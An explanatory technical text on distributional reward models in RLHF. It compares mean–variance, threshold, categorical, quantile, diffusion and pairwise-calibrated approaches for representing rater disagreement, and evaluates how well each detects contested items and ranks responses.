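Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying them all by the same positive constant leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Thurstone's formula and cancels.

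In the worked item, the model predicts that A gets the higher reward for 71% of raters. The prediction is still 71% if the means are 2.0 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 2, or if the means are 100 and 20 and both standard deviations are 100. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the prediction unchanged, as with Bradley–Terry rewards.

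A common change of scale would be easy to live with if it were the only problem. Doubling every standard deviation doesn't change which responses have the largest. Nor does it affect the summary measure that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for a whole dataset:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of σ²).

This is the share of all variation in reward that the responses themselves explain, and the rest is the effect of hidden context.

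Fang and colleagues state their result for a single constant, but the ambiguity goes further. Both responses in an item answer the same prompt, so a model could use a different constant for every prompt without changing any predicted vote. For example, it could give all responses to one prompt ten times the spread of all responses to another, as long as it scaled their means to match. We then couldn't tell from comparisons which of the two prompts is more divisive, and the rescaling would also change r².

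Within a single prompt, the votes may not even determine the relative spreads, because there can be fewer win rates than unknowns. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and n means and n standard deviations to estimate. Two of these can be set arbitrarily because of the shift and the change of scale.

| Responses to the prompt | Win rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
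| 4 | 6 | 6 |

Win rates can determine the remaining means and variances only if a prompt has at least four responses. Most datasets have two per prompt, so the model must estimate the variances from what it has learned on other prompts. This may work well when similar responses divide raters in similar ways, but the estimates depend on the network and its training as well as on the votes.

If the rewards of two responses can be correlated, their correlation is another unknown. The difference between the rewards has variance 2 when each has a standard deviation of 1 and they are uncorrelated, but also when each has a standard deviation of 1.41 and their correlation is 0.5. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between pairs can't recover such correlations, and argues for asking raters to choose among three responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves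 a related result for raters whose choices depend partly on their attention and partly on default tendencies. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparison rates exactly, so more votes of the same kind or a larger reward model wouldn't help identify the rewards.

The cut-offs of Zhang and colleagues fix the scale by giving the rewards a unit. Doubling all the means and standard deviations in the worked item halves the probability of a tie from 24% to 12% and raises the probability that a rater finds A significantly better from 31% to 51%, so the five labels can distinguish the two versions. But votes on the difference still don't show which response is more divisive. If ρ is 0, standard deviations of 1 and 1 produce the same distribution of differences as standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2.

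### Two quality thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to judge each response on its own as well as in pairs. They choose two fixed levels of quality, τ₁ and a higher one, τ₂, and record whether the response reaches each. The labels amount to a rating of bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response reaches the lower and the higher threshold. In the model,

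q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ).

These are two equations with two unknowns. Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 90% of raters place a response above the lower threshold and 10% place it above the upper one, z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −1.28. The standard deviation is 2/2.56, or 0.78, and the mean is 0. Most raters find this response passable. For another response, the shares are 60% and 40%, which gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.95. In this case, 40% of raters call the response good, 40% call it bad, and 20% are in between. Raters who compared the two responses directly would split evenly, so their votes wouldn't show which response was divisive.

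In this solution the thresholds determine both the mean and the standard deviation, so in principle the model needs no comparisons. In practice, one label per response isn't enough to estimate a probability, so the reward model has to estimate q₁ and q₂ by pooling similar responses. The second label also adds little to the first if the thresholds are too close together, and nearly every response gets the same label if they are too extreme.

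Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of data at once. Their loss is

total loss = preference loss + λ × threshold loss.

The preference loss compares the predicted win probability with the vote share, and the threshold loss is the negative log-probability of the response's bad, normal or good label. In their experiments with language models, λ is 0.1. They count a tie as half a vote for each side and ignore the strength of a preference. They also discard every item whose vote share is exactly one half, so a 2–2 split contributes nothing to the preference loss.

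### What does the recovered variance measure?

The proof assumes that the threshold labels come from the same spread of opinion as the votes, as if a randomly chosen rater judged whether each response is good enough. Over many such labels, divisive responses reach the thresholds less predictably than uncontroversial ones.

For their experiments on preference datasets, which often lack coarse ratings of individual responses, Fang and colleagues generated the threshold labels automatically. In one version, an existing reward model from the Skywork series scores every response. In two others, a DeepSeek language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness, completeness and conciseness, and the score is a weighted sum of these ratings. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so each response is labelled as being in the bottom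 quarter, the middle half or the top quarter.

Each of these sources gives a response a single score. People may disagree sharply over whether the long necklace answer is any good, but its label does not record that disagreement. If the mean–variance model predicted the scorer perfectly, q₁ and q₂ would be 0 or 1, and the threshold loss would favour a standard deviation close to zero. Any spread the model learns from the threshold labels alone therefore reflects how hard the scorer is to predict, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty than to disagreement among raters.

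Human disagreement enters through the preference loss, but the spread it implies also depends on the AI system that scores the responses. A 3–1 vote for A fixes the ratio of the gap in means to the combined spread, √(σ_A² + σ_B²), at about 0.67. If the AI system's threshold labels place A's mean 2 points above B's, the combined spread must be about 3. If they place it only 0.2 points above, the combined spread must be about 0.3.

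A real model balances these pressures and shares parameters across items, so the effect will rarely be that clean. But the model should still tend to predict a large variance where raters split over a pair of responses to which the scorer gives clearly different scores. The raters may have tastes that the scorer doesn't capture, or the scorer may be wrong about the pair, and the variance alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

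Fang and colleagues recover the true means and variances in a simulation, but they draw each simulated threshold label from the response's own reward distribution, as the proof requires. They also show that the method tolerates having up to 40% of these labels moved to a wrong class at random, but this doesn't test labels that leave out human disagreement altogether. On HelpSteer2, the model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without thresholds and less so with them. The thresholds evidently change what the second output represents, but the weaker correlation isn't evidence that σ tracks disagreement among people.

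Human labels would provide a better test, and Fang and colleagues' method allows for them. The individual HelpSteer2 ratings that Zhang and colleagues released would be suitable. A developer could set the thresholds at, say, 3 and 5 on the five-point scale and use each rater's score as a separate label. With so few raters, the shares for any one response would be rough, but the labels would at least contain the disagreement that σ is supposed to measure. Training the same model separately on these labels and the AI-generated ones would show how much of its variance comes from the scorer.

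## How can a reward model represent raters who split into opposing groups?

Suppose half of the raters give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, and a mean–variance reward model could learn both numbers exactly. But the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. It puts 38% of raters between 2 and 4, where there are none, and 32% outside the scale.

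The large standard deviation shows that raters disagree about the response, but not how their ratings are distributed. All three rows below have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so a mean–variance model gives the same output for each, though only in the last do the raters split into a low group and a high group.

| Share of raters who give each score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
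| Even spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half in the middle | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Nobody in the middle | 17% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 17% |

A reward model can preserve the shape of a split rating distribution by predicting the share of raters at each score, by predicting percentiles, or by producing random samples of the reward. Alternatively, a developer can train several reward functions that rank responses differently.

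### Predicting the share of raters at each score

In addition to their mean–variance model, Zhang and colleagues train a five-way classifier on HelpSteer2. For each response it outputs a probability for each of the five scores, so it can put half on 1 and half on 5. The loss is again the KL divergence between the distribution of the raters' scores and the prediction. If two of four raters give a 1 and two give a 5, the loss is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, when the model predicts 20% for every score, and 0.11 when it predicts 45% for 1 and 45% for 5.

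Zhang and colleagues decide which of two responses is better by comparing their expected scores. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. The product is the chance that, of two raters drawn independently at random, the first gives a 1 and the second gives a 5. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5.

This measure detects only extreme opposition. It is 0.04 for the even spread in the table and 0.03 for the row with nobody in the middle, and it is zero if half the raters give a 2 and the other half give a 4. A developer who cares about milder splits could calculate a different measure from the same five probabilities.

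The classifier needs scores for individual responses, so Zhang and colleagues could train it on HelpSteer2 but not on MultiPref, where raters only compared responses. Its loss also ignores the order of the scores. If a rater gives a 5, the loss depends only on the probability assigned to 5, not on whether the rest is assigned to 4 or to 1. Wang and colleagues mention another categorical reward model, DPRM, that uses an optimal-transport loss. Such losses increase with the distance that probability has to move, so predicting a 4 instead of a 5 is a small error.

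A reward model can also predict half 1s and half 5s when raters agree completely. Suppose a response is a mathematical proof, and every rater gives it a 5 if it is valid and a 1 if it is not. A classifier that cannot tell valid proofs from invalid ones minimises its loss by predicting half 1s and half 5s. It would predict the same for a response that divides raters, so its output does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Quantile and diffusion models share this problem, because they too predict a spread of scores from only the prompt and the response.

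### Predicting percentiles

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, proposed a model that outputs a grid of evenly spaced percentiles. Take a grid of the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th. If half the raters give a 1 and half a 5, the lowest four percentiles are all 1 and the highest four are all 5. The jump between them marks the empty middle. (The 50th could be any number from 1 to 5.)

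Each percentile has its own loss. Write τ for the percentile as a fraction, m for the prediction and y for a rater's score. Then

loss = τ(y − m) if y ≥ m, and (1 − τ)(m − y) if y < m.

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9. If a rater gives a 4, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction of 3 and 0.1 for a prediction of 5. Because the loss is nine times as large when the prediction is a point too low, training raises the prediction until only about one score in ten lies above it. Squared error would be the same for both predictions, and the prediction would settle at the mean.

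Dorka trains the model in two stages on top of a frozen Llama 3. In the first stage, separate linear layers learn the percentiles of each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, from absolute scores. In the second, a small gating network learns to compute a weight for each attribute from the prompt, and the model uses these weights to average the attributes at every percentile. The gating network can be trained on comparisons alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss with the mean of the combined distribution as the reward.

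Averaging percentiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. It amounts to assuming that raters come in the same order on every attribute, so whoever is at the 10th percentile for helpfulness is also at the 10th for harmlessness. Suppose half the scores on each attribute are 1s and half are 5s, and the raters who find the response helpful are exactly the ones who find it harmful. With equal weights, every rater's overall score is 3, but the averaged percentiles still show two opposing groups.

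Wang and colleagues object to quantile models because the predicted quantiles can cross and the tails are unstable. Quantiles cross when, for example, the layer for the 60th percentile returns a lower number than the layer for the 50th, which is impossible for real percentiles. The tails are unstable presumably because few scores lie near the extremes.

### Drawing samples from a learned distribution

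A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent raters who split between 1 and 5, but a five-way classifier can. Wang and colleagues also argue that normal, categorical and quantile models all cannot represent several peaks, but this classifier is a counterexample. The better argument for their diffusion reward model is that it needs no fixed grid of scores or percentiles.

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. They learn to remove noise, and then turn pure noise into a picture by removing a little at a time. Here the end product is a reward. A frozen language model converts the prompt and response into a vector, and a small network that receives this vector does the rest. One round of training goes like this:

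1. Take a response with a known reward.
2. Pick a noise level at random and mix the reward with random normal noise.
3. Give the network the noisy reward, the noise level and the vector, and have it predict the noise.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

The mixing rule is

noisy reward = √ᾱ × reward + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise,

where ᾱ is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when there is almost nothing else. Count scores from the middle of the scale, so that the two groups of raters are at −2 and 2. With ᾱ = 0.64, a reward of 2 and noise of 0.5 give 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. A reward of −2 would have needed noise of 5.8 to end up in the same place, so the network can safely attribute the 1.9 to the upper group. With ᾱ = 0.04, a noisy reward of 0.3 is only slightly more likely to have come from the upper group than from the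 lower (56% to 44%), and the best prediction is a compromise.

Sampling starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. The early steps hardly favour either group. As the noise falls, small differences between samples grow, so some finish near −2 and others near 2. Wang and colleagues use the mean of 32 samples as the reward for each response.

Their main version predicts 19 attributes at once and computes the loss only on those that a training example includes. Each sample is a full set of attribute scores, so in principle the model can represent raters who find a response both helpful and harmful, which Dorka's averaged percentiles cannot do.

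The samples may not match the raters' scores, because each training example has only one set of rewards. Unless the data lists every rater's score as a separate example, the network never trains on conflicting scores for the same response, and any spread it learns comes from differences between similar responses.

The sampling procedure also distorts the learned distribution. During training, Wang and colleagues sometimes withhold the vector so that the network also learns to remove noise without it. During sampling, they multiply the difference the vector makes to each prediction by 7. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, would preserve the learned distribution if the factor were 1. With a factor of 7, the samples roughly follow p⁷/u⁶, where p is the learned probability of a score with the vector and u is the probability without it. If two scores are equally likely without the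 vector, a 70–30 split between them with it becomes more than 99 to 1 in the samples. This approximation is crude and the real effect may be much milder, but the share of samples at a low score is not a reliable estimate of the share of raters who would give it.

### Artificial rewards for comparison data

Comparison data contains no known rewards to mix with noise, so Wang and colleagues assign them in a second version, built on 273,000 pairs. The preferred response gets 0.5 and the rejected one gets −0.5. The loss is the usual noise-prediction error plus a Bradley–Terry loss weighted by one half, calculated on the rewards that the network recovers from the noisy ones.

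Because the gap is fixed at one point, the targets don't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones. If a developer enters the four votes on the necklace item as four examples, the long response has a target of 0.5 three times and −0.5 once. Training with the noise-prediction loss then produces two peaks, with 75% and 25% of the probability. The same votes would produce the same peaks even if each rater had chosen at random, with a 75% chance of picking the long response. Separate peaks learned from comparison data are therefore not evidence of opposing groups, because they are already present in the targets.

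The Bradley–Terry part of the loss, by contrast, discourages spread. If the recovered reward for A is 3 points above B's half of the time and 3 points below it the other half, the average predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If the votes are also split evenly, the loss for that prediction should be ln 2, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the loss for each recovered pair of rewards and then average, which gives 1.55. Identical, fixed rewards for the two responses would also give a predicted vote share of 50%, but with a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is a kind of upper bound on the loss for the whole distribution and not equivalent to it.

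### A set of reward functions that votes like the raters

Halpern and colleagues start from vote shares, so they don't need scores. Their model is a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. Each function counts as a vote for whichever response it gives the higher reward. On the necklace item, raters voted 3–1 for the long answer. The model can match that split exactly with two functions, one with weight 0.75 that ranks the long answer higher and one with weight 0.25 that ranks the short answer higher.

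They call this property pairwise calibration. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A to B, and p̂ the total weight of the functions that rank A higher. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)², over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the typical error in a vote share is at most 10 percentage points.

A function's vote counts in full even if its reward gap is tiny. Halpern and colleagues justify this by their plan to train a separate policy on each function. With a weak drift penalty, each policy will nearly always choose the response its function scores higher, even if the gap is small.

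Halpern and colleagues prove that 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the calibration error at or below ε. The proof assumes that every rater has a consistent ranking of responses that some reward function can reproduce. They draw k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of all raters prefers A on an item, the share of the k who prefer A has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The expected calibration error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one group of k raters must have an error no larger than that average. For ε = 0.01, 25 functions are enough, however many raters there are.

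This shows that a small set exists, but it doesn't provide one, because nobody observes a rater's complete reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt whose vote shares are known exactly, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

A calibrated set might also include a function whose rankings almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the weight such functions can hold. For any β of at least 2, the functions that disagree with raters more than β times as often as the best single function does, plus a margin that shrinks with ε, hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. A developer can remove them with a bounded loss of calibration.

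The guarantee is weakest on contested data. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of an item's raters chose the majority option, so even the best single function disagrees with 37% of votes. No function can disagree with raters more than 100% of the time, so β can't usefully exceed 1/0.37, or 2.7. The theorem then allows such outliers up to 59% of the weight, even in a perfectly calibrated set. For a dataset of Reddit summaries with 84% agreement, the limit is 19%.

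### Training on what the earlier functions got wrong

Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward function at a time. They fit the first function to the vote shares with a squared-error loss. They then compare the set's vote share with the raters' on every item, train another function on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights. In their experiments, they repeat this until they have eight functions, each starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.

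They give the new model's target as the plain residual, p − p̂. Taken literally, this can't be quite right. Where all the raters and the existing set prefer A, the residual is 0, and a model that learned to predict a probability of 0 for A would rank B higher. They also remark that residuals can exceed 1, which a difference between two shares cannot, so they presumably rescale it. A natural version asks what vote a new function with weight α would have to cast to correct the total:

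target = (p − (1 − α)p̂) / α.

Suppose the set so far has one function, which always sides with the majority, and the new one will have a weight of 0.25.

| Votes (A–B) | Existing set's vote share for A | Target for the new function |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–2 | 1 (if it ranks A higher) | −1 |

The new function should agree with the existing one where the raters were unanimous, but it should rank B higher where they split. A predicted probability cannot equal −1, but using −1 as the target pushes the prediction more strongly in the same direction.

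Even a set that matches the population exactly won't get a perfect score on real votes, because four raters are only a small sample. If 75% of people prefer A, the vote share among four raters has a variance of 0.047, so the set's average squared error would also be 0.047. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sampling error adds the same constant to every set's expected error, so it doesn't change which set is best.

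### Vote shares do not reveal the groups

The functions may not correspond to groups of raters. In the example, the second function collects the dissenting vote on every 3–1 item, and those votes may come from different people with different reasons. If one person dislikes long answers and another objects to a refusal, a function that combines their dissents need not match the views of either.

Better training would not solve this, since infinitely many populations can produce the same vote shares. Here are three, for one prompt with three responses:

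| Rankings in the population | Vote share for any pair | Raters who rank B first |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 0% |
| Half B, A, C and half C, A, B | 50% | 50% |
| All six orders, equally common | 50% | 33% |

B is everyone's second choice in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any set that matches the vote shares. They point out that learning which of several responses people like best would require richer questions, such as asking raters to rank them.

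Recording who cast each vote would also help, because it would show whether the same people dissent together across items. Halpern and colleagues choose not to rely on rater identities. They argue that people's preferences shift with context, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### Scores for one response, or viewpoints across responses

Categorical, quantile and diffusion models describe how scores for one response are spread, but not whether raters who like one response also like another. Suppose half the raters give response A a 4 and the rest give it a 1, while half give response B a 5 and the rest give it a 2. The two score distributions are the same whether the raters who gave A a 4 gave B a 5 or a 2.

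| Who gives the high scores | Raters who prefer B |
|---|---|
| The same half for both responses | 100% |
| Opposite halves | 50% |
| Unrelated halves | 75% |

The two score distributions are identical in all three cases, so a developer has to assume a correlation to predict a vote from them, as with the mean–variance model. Treating the scores as independent gives 75% in every case. A pairwise-calibrated set of reward functions has to predict the vote correctly in each case, and it can because every function ranks both responses.

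Such a set contains no information about how strongly raters feel, though, so it cannot distinguish a near-tie from a polarised item. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares has the same limitation, but a five-way classifier trained on individual scores can make the distinction.

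## Do distributional reward models detect disagreement, and do they rank responses better?

Ranking and detecting disagreement need separate tests, because a reward model that ranks responses well may still be useless for finding contested items. On the necklace item, a model could correctly give the long answer the higher reward without showing that a quarter of people disagree.

The usual test of ranking is accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher reward to the response that a rater chose. For detection, Zhang and colleagues use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Each item gets a score for how much disagreement the model predicts. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested item has a higher score than a randomly chosen agreed one, with equal scores counting as half. Suppose two contested items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three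 agreed items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The contested item scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that agreed items tend to score higher than contested ones.

### Better detection, equal accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out items from each dataset. They measured accuracy against every rater's vote, so no model can score above 75% on an item where raters split 3–1.

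The ordinary reward models in this experiment gave contested items reward gaps much like those of agreed items, though ideally the gaps would be small. One model, trained with squared error to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores aggregated across raters, had an average gap of 1.57 points on items where no rater rejected the majority's choice and 1.22 on contested items. On the most polarised items, where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it, the gap was 1.34. Even items that most raters called a tie had an average gap of 0.86.

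To test detection with a single-number model, Zhang and colleagues treat a smaller gap as a sign of a more contested item. For mean–variance models the score is, in effect,

λ(σ_A + σ_B) − |μ_A − μ_B|,

so a large spread counts towards disagreement and a large gap in means counts against it. They tuned λ on 500 separate items.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
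|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B, published model) | 0.651 | – | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron (70B, published model) | 0.638 | – | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Squared error, aggregated scores | – | 0.669 | – | 0.488 |
| Squared error, every rater's score | – | 0.675 | – | 0.481 |
| Mean–variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.573 |
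| Mean-Var (KL) | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | 0.659 | – | 0.648 |

Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels and Mean-Var (KL) rank responses about equally well, with accuracies 0.1 percentage points apart on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When Bradley–Terry was trained on every vote instead, its accuracy was 1.5 points lower on MultiPref and 0.5 points lower on HelpSteer2. Differences this small could easily be chance on 500 items, but they give no reason to expect a benefit.

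Detection does improve, with AUROC rising from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.582 on HelpSteer2. The classifier reaches 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but loses some accuracy. If the test sets have the same share of contested items as the full datasets, the 95% margin on each AUROC is about ±0.05 to 0.06. That is too wide to distinguish Mean-Var (KL) from the winners-only version on HelpSteer2, and the classifier's lead there is also uncertain.

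The improvement also looks larger than it is because the single-number models start below 0.5. Nemotron's 0.400 on MultiPref means that contested items tended to have larger gaps than agreed ones, possibly because the agreed items include some that most raters called a tie, which also have small gaps. A developer who reversed the rule and flagged items with large gaps would get an AUROC of 0.600 from Nemotron, close to the 0.615 of Mean-Var (KL), without predicting a variance. The developer would need separate data to choose the direction, but Zhang and colleagues also used separate data to choose λ. Reversing the rule would hardly help on HelpSteer2, where every single-number model is close to 0.5.

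Unlike Bradley–Terry, Mean-Var (KL) predicts a variance and learns from ties and the strength of each preference. The winners-only model, which uses the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, also predicts a variance but learns only from which response won. It achieves nearly all of Mean-Var (KL)'s improvement over Bradley–Terry on HelpSteer2 and slightly under three-fifths of it on MultiPref. The comparison doesn't include a model trained directly to label items as contested or agreed, so it doesn't show whether predicting rewards is a sensible way to detect disagreement.

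### What an AUROC near 0.6 is worth to someone who filters

Suppose a developer uses one of these models to drop the 20% of items that look most contested. An AUROC alone doesn't determine how many of the dropped items would really be contested, so the results below assume that the scores of contested and agreed items follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| Detector | Contested items in the dataset | Contested items among those dropped | Share of all contested items caught |
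|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-Var (KL), MultiPref | 39% | 53% | 27% |
| Mean-Var (KL), HelpSteer2 | 24% | 32% | 27% |
| Five-way classifier, HelpSteer2 | 24% | 39% | 32% |

Dropping the same number of items at random would remove 20% of the contested ones. On 10,000 MultiPref items, the filter would remove about 1,060 contested items and 940 agreed ones, and leave about 2,840 contested items in the training data. On HelpSteer2, most of the items it removed would be ones the raters agreed on.

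But some of these apparent mistakes come from chance in the votes. In a simple example, 95% of people prefer the better response on half of the items and 75% on the other half. If four raters vote on each item and any split counts as contested, a detector that always identified the kind of item correctly would have an AUROC of only 0.75. Many of the divisive items would get a unanimous vote by chance, and some of the others would split. So an item that the filter removes despite a unanimous vote may be one that four other raters would have split on.

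Additional votes are also a noisy guide. In the same population, if a developer asked two more people about each item and flagged it when they disagreed, the AUROC against the original four votes would be 0.57, slightly below that of the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model is cheaper than collecting several votes on every item. By this rough comparison, a trained detector may be about as informative as two extra votes, but two votes are a poor basis for discarding an item.

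### Do predicted distributions match people's ratings?

The diffusion reward model produces a distribution for each response, so Wang and colleagues could compare that distribution with the ratings several people gave the response in HelpSteer2. Their most demanding baseline predicts the same distribution for every response, namely the overall distribution of ratings.

The table gives three distances, and lower is better for each. The Wasserstein distance is how far, in rating points, probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the five ratings and can be at most 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

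| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for every response | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

On helpfulness, the diffusion model is closer to the human ratings than the fixed distribution is by all three measures. On correctness, it is closer only by Wasserstein distance and does worse on the other two. A prediction scores better on Wasserstein distance if it is in the right region of the scale, while the other two measures compare the ratings one by one. The model has evidently learned which responses people rate highly, but on correctness it hasn't learned the shape of the ratings any better than the fixed distribution captures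 it.

The distances look large partly because each response has only three to five ratings. In the earlier example of one broadly shared opinion, half of the people give the middle rating. Even a model that predicted the population's shares exactly would have an average L1 distance of 0.83 from the ratings of three people in that example. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the distances themselves.

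Wang and colleagues also sorted responses by how much raters disagreed about their helpfulness, and counted how often the model's samples fell into separate clusters. This happened for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. They conclude that the learned distributions capture signals associated with disagreement.

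The association is real but weak. As a yes-or-no detector of disagreement, the presence of several peaks has an AUROC of 0.63 for polarised responses against low-disagreement ones and 0.59 for all responses with a range of at least two points. These values are close to those of the much simpler models that Zhang and colleagues trained, although the two tests aren't equivalent, since one concerns single responses and the other concerns pairs. Low-disagreement responses are also more numerous and make up about 47% of all outputs with several peaks, so seeing such an output is little help in judging whether people disagree.

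### Can a language model predict disagreement by reasoning?

Instead of training a detector, a developer might ask a capable language model to judge the two responses and treat the pairs it calls ties as contested. Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model judge with the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automated chat benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.1% of agreed items and 73.8% of contested ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Detecting contested items from these ties would give an AUROC of 0.50 on MultiPref and 0.54 on HelpSteer2.

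*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* had models predict the variation in human labels directly, rather than looking for signs of disagreement in a judge's verdicts. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse at this, while prompting ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped. A plausible explanation is that training on checkable problems rewards converging on one answer, when the task is to estimate how many people would give each answer. Stronger reasoning therefore does not guarantee better detection of disagreement, but step-by-step prompting is worth testing on preference items.

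### Matching vote shares

Halpern and colleagues test whether their set of reward functions reproduces the share of raters who prefer each response, which falls between ranking and detection. They report a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward could achieve. A single deterministic reward in effect predicts that all raters prefer the same response, so its squared error is at least (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, when raters split 3–1, and always 0.25 when they split 2–2.

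Beating the best single reward is harder on some datasets than on others. Let m be the share of raters who choose an item's majority option. A trivial set made up of any reward function and its exact opposite, each with weight one half, predicts a 50–50 split on every item, so its squared error is (m − 0.5)². The best single reward has an error of (1 − m)². The first error minus the second is m − 0.75, so the trivial set wins whenever the average majority share is below 75%. That average is 63% in MultiPref and 84% in the Reddit summaries, so beating the best single reward is easy on MultiPref but a real achievement on the summaries.

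If the aim is only to predict how raters will split, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares is a more natural comparison than a deterministic vote. The deterministic vote is the right comparison when a developer trains a separate policy on each reward function.

### Does predicting a variance improve the ranking?

Fang and colleagues test ranking more broadly. They train on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, in which the ten "raters" are reward models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the range across the three AI systems that supplied quality thresholds.

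| Size and training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Mean–variance | Mean–variance with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
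| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

Without thresholds, the mean–variance model beats Bradley–Terry on vote shares in three rows and loses in three, and Fang and colleagues call the two comparable. This result also casts doubt on the very low accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for the winners-only model. Both groups use essentially the same formula for the probability of a vote, so the poor ranking probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues trained their model rather than from the formula.

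Using vote shares instead of majority labels doesn't consistently change accuracy either, but it tends to improve calibration. Cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was worse with majority labels in five of the six rows. On MultiPref at 8 billion parameters, it was 0.58 with vote shares and 0.90 with majority labels. RewardBench has a single correct answer for each comparison, so cross-entropy here measures overconfidence, not how well a model predicts a split among raters.

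The models with thresholds are usually the most accurate, but they were also trained on quality labels from AI systems that themselves score well on RewardBench. The Skywork reward model scores 93.1% there, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. The biggest gains at 8 billion parameters came on MultiPref, where plain Bradley–Terry scored 72.6%, well below all three. On HelpSteer2, where it already scored 87.1%, thresholds added at most 1.7 points. We'd expect this pattern if the gains came mainly from information about good answers in the quality labels. The baselines don't include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels, which would separate that effect from the benefit of a well-identified variance.

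The gains are smaller on human preferences. In the preference part of PPE, a benchmark with about 16,000 comparisons of real human preferences, the threshold models were never more than 1.4 points above Bradley–Terry on vote shares in these six settings. Fang and colleagues compare the models on accuracy and calibration, so the results don't show whether thresholds make the variance better at detecting contested items.

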